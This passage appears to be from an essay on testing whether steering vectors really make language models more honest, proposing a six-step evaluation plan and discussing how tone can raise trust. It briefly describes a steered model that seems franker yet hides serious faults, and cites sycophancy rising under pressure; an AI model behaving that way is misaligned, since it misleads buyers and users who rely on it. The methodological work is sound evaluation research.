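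A correlation would not show how small the effect is. If four doses gave honesty scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80, and declaration rates of 50%, 50.5%, 51.5% and 52%, the correlation would be 0.99. But the declaration rate would rise by only two percentage points, and a buyer would hardly notice that difference in declared faults.

The average could also hide a large change. The model might now declare 80% of small faults, up from 50%, but only 24% of serious ones, down from 50%. If the two kinds are equally common, the overall rate rises only from 50% to 52%. Researchers would need to report the two rates separately to show that the model had become more frank only about faults that don't matter.

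### A test plan

A claim that the vector makes the model more honest would need something like the following.

1. Choose an outcome that a program can record, such as a ticked box, a payment or a deleted file. Counting words avoids a judge but may not measure the trait. Contreras counted refusal phrases as a sign of guardedness, and the count turned out to have a correlation of −0.42 with human ratings, so he didn't interpret it.

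2. Keep some tasks out of the extraction and tuning. If the vector comes from questions about admitting mistakes, test it on laptop sales and expense claims.

3. Fix the layer and dose before looking at the outcome. Wu and Henriksson used a dose of 2 and one layer near the middle of each model for every trait, which prevents choosing a flattering result. But a dose of 2 affected Qwen3-4B's answers far more than Qwen3-32B's. A rule might be fairer than a number, such as the largest dose that keeps coherence above 75 on a separate set of prompts.

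4. Run the unsteered model and several control vectors on the same tasks, including the random-direction and shortcut controls that Kocielnik and colleagues used.

5. Add prompts that compete with the trait, such as telling the model that it earns a commission on every sale. Vary the tone separately. For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), researchers gave different chatbots identical instructions about tone and formatting, and changed only how they responded to the user's views. In the laptop test, one could ask the steered model for curt messages and see whether it still declares more faults.

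6. Continue for many turns, with a buyer who keeps asking questions or pressing for a particular answer. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) reports that across 300 conversations with 13 unsteered models, the rate of sycophancy under direct questioning rose from 22% to 71%. A test that stopped after one reply would have missed most of it.

Few research groups will be able to run every combination of these conditions. The recorded outcome and the control vectors matter most, because extra prompts or turns can't fix a measure that tracks wording rather than behaviour, or rule out that any vector would have the same effect. If a model passed every test in the plan, researchers could conclude that it is honest in sales and expense claims at the tested dose. They could reasonably guess that it is also honest about its own coding mistakes, but the plan doesn't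 test that.

### Style is behaviour too

One could object that this separates style from behaviour, even though most of what a chatbot does is write. A model that answers a grieving user coldly has treated that person badly, regardless of how it would act in an economic game.

The objection is right for many products. If a user wants emojis or short, punchy sentences and a vector adds them without making the text worse, there is no need to test how the model divides $100. A developer who claims only that a vector makes a tutor sound warmer should test whether students find the tutor warmer over a whole lesson.

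In Rehani and colleagues' two main studies, readers who rated a chatbot as more excited tended to trust it more (correlations of 0.24 and 0.25) and to say they would use it (0.29 and 0.32), while those who rated it as more obsequious tended to trust it less. These are correlations among people reading somebody else's conversation, so they don't show that making a chatbot sound more excited would increase trust.

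If tone does affect trust, however, a change of style can do harm even if the model's decisions stay the same. Buyers who read the steered model's frank messages may stop inspecting the laptops themselves, although the model still hides nearly half the faults. They would then be worse off than with the unsteered model, whose evasive messages at least gave them a reason to check. A developer who wants only a friendlier or franker tone should therefore also record the model's decisions, to ensure users' trust doesn't rise faster than the model's reliability.
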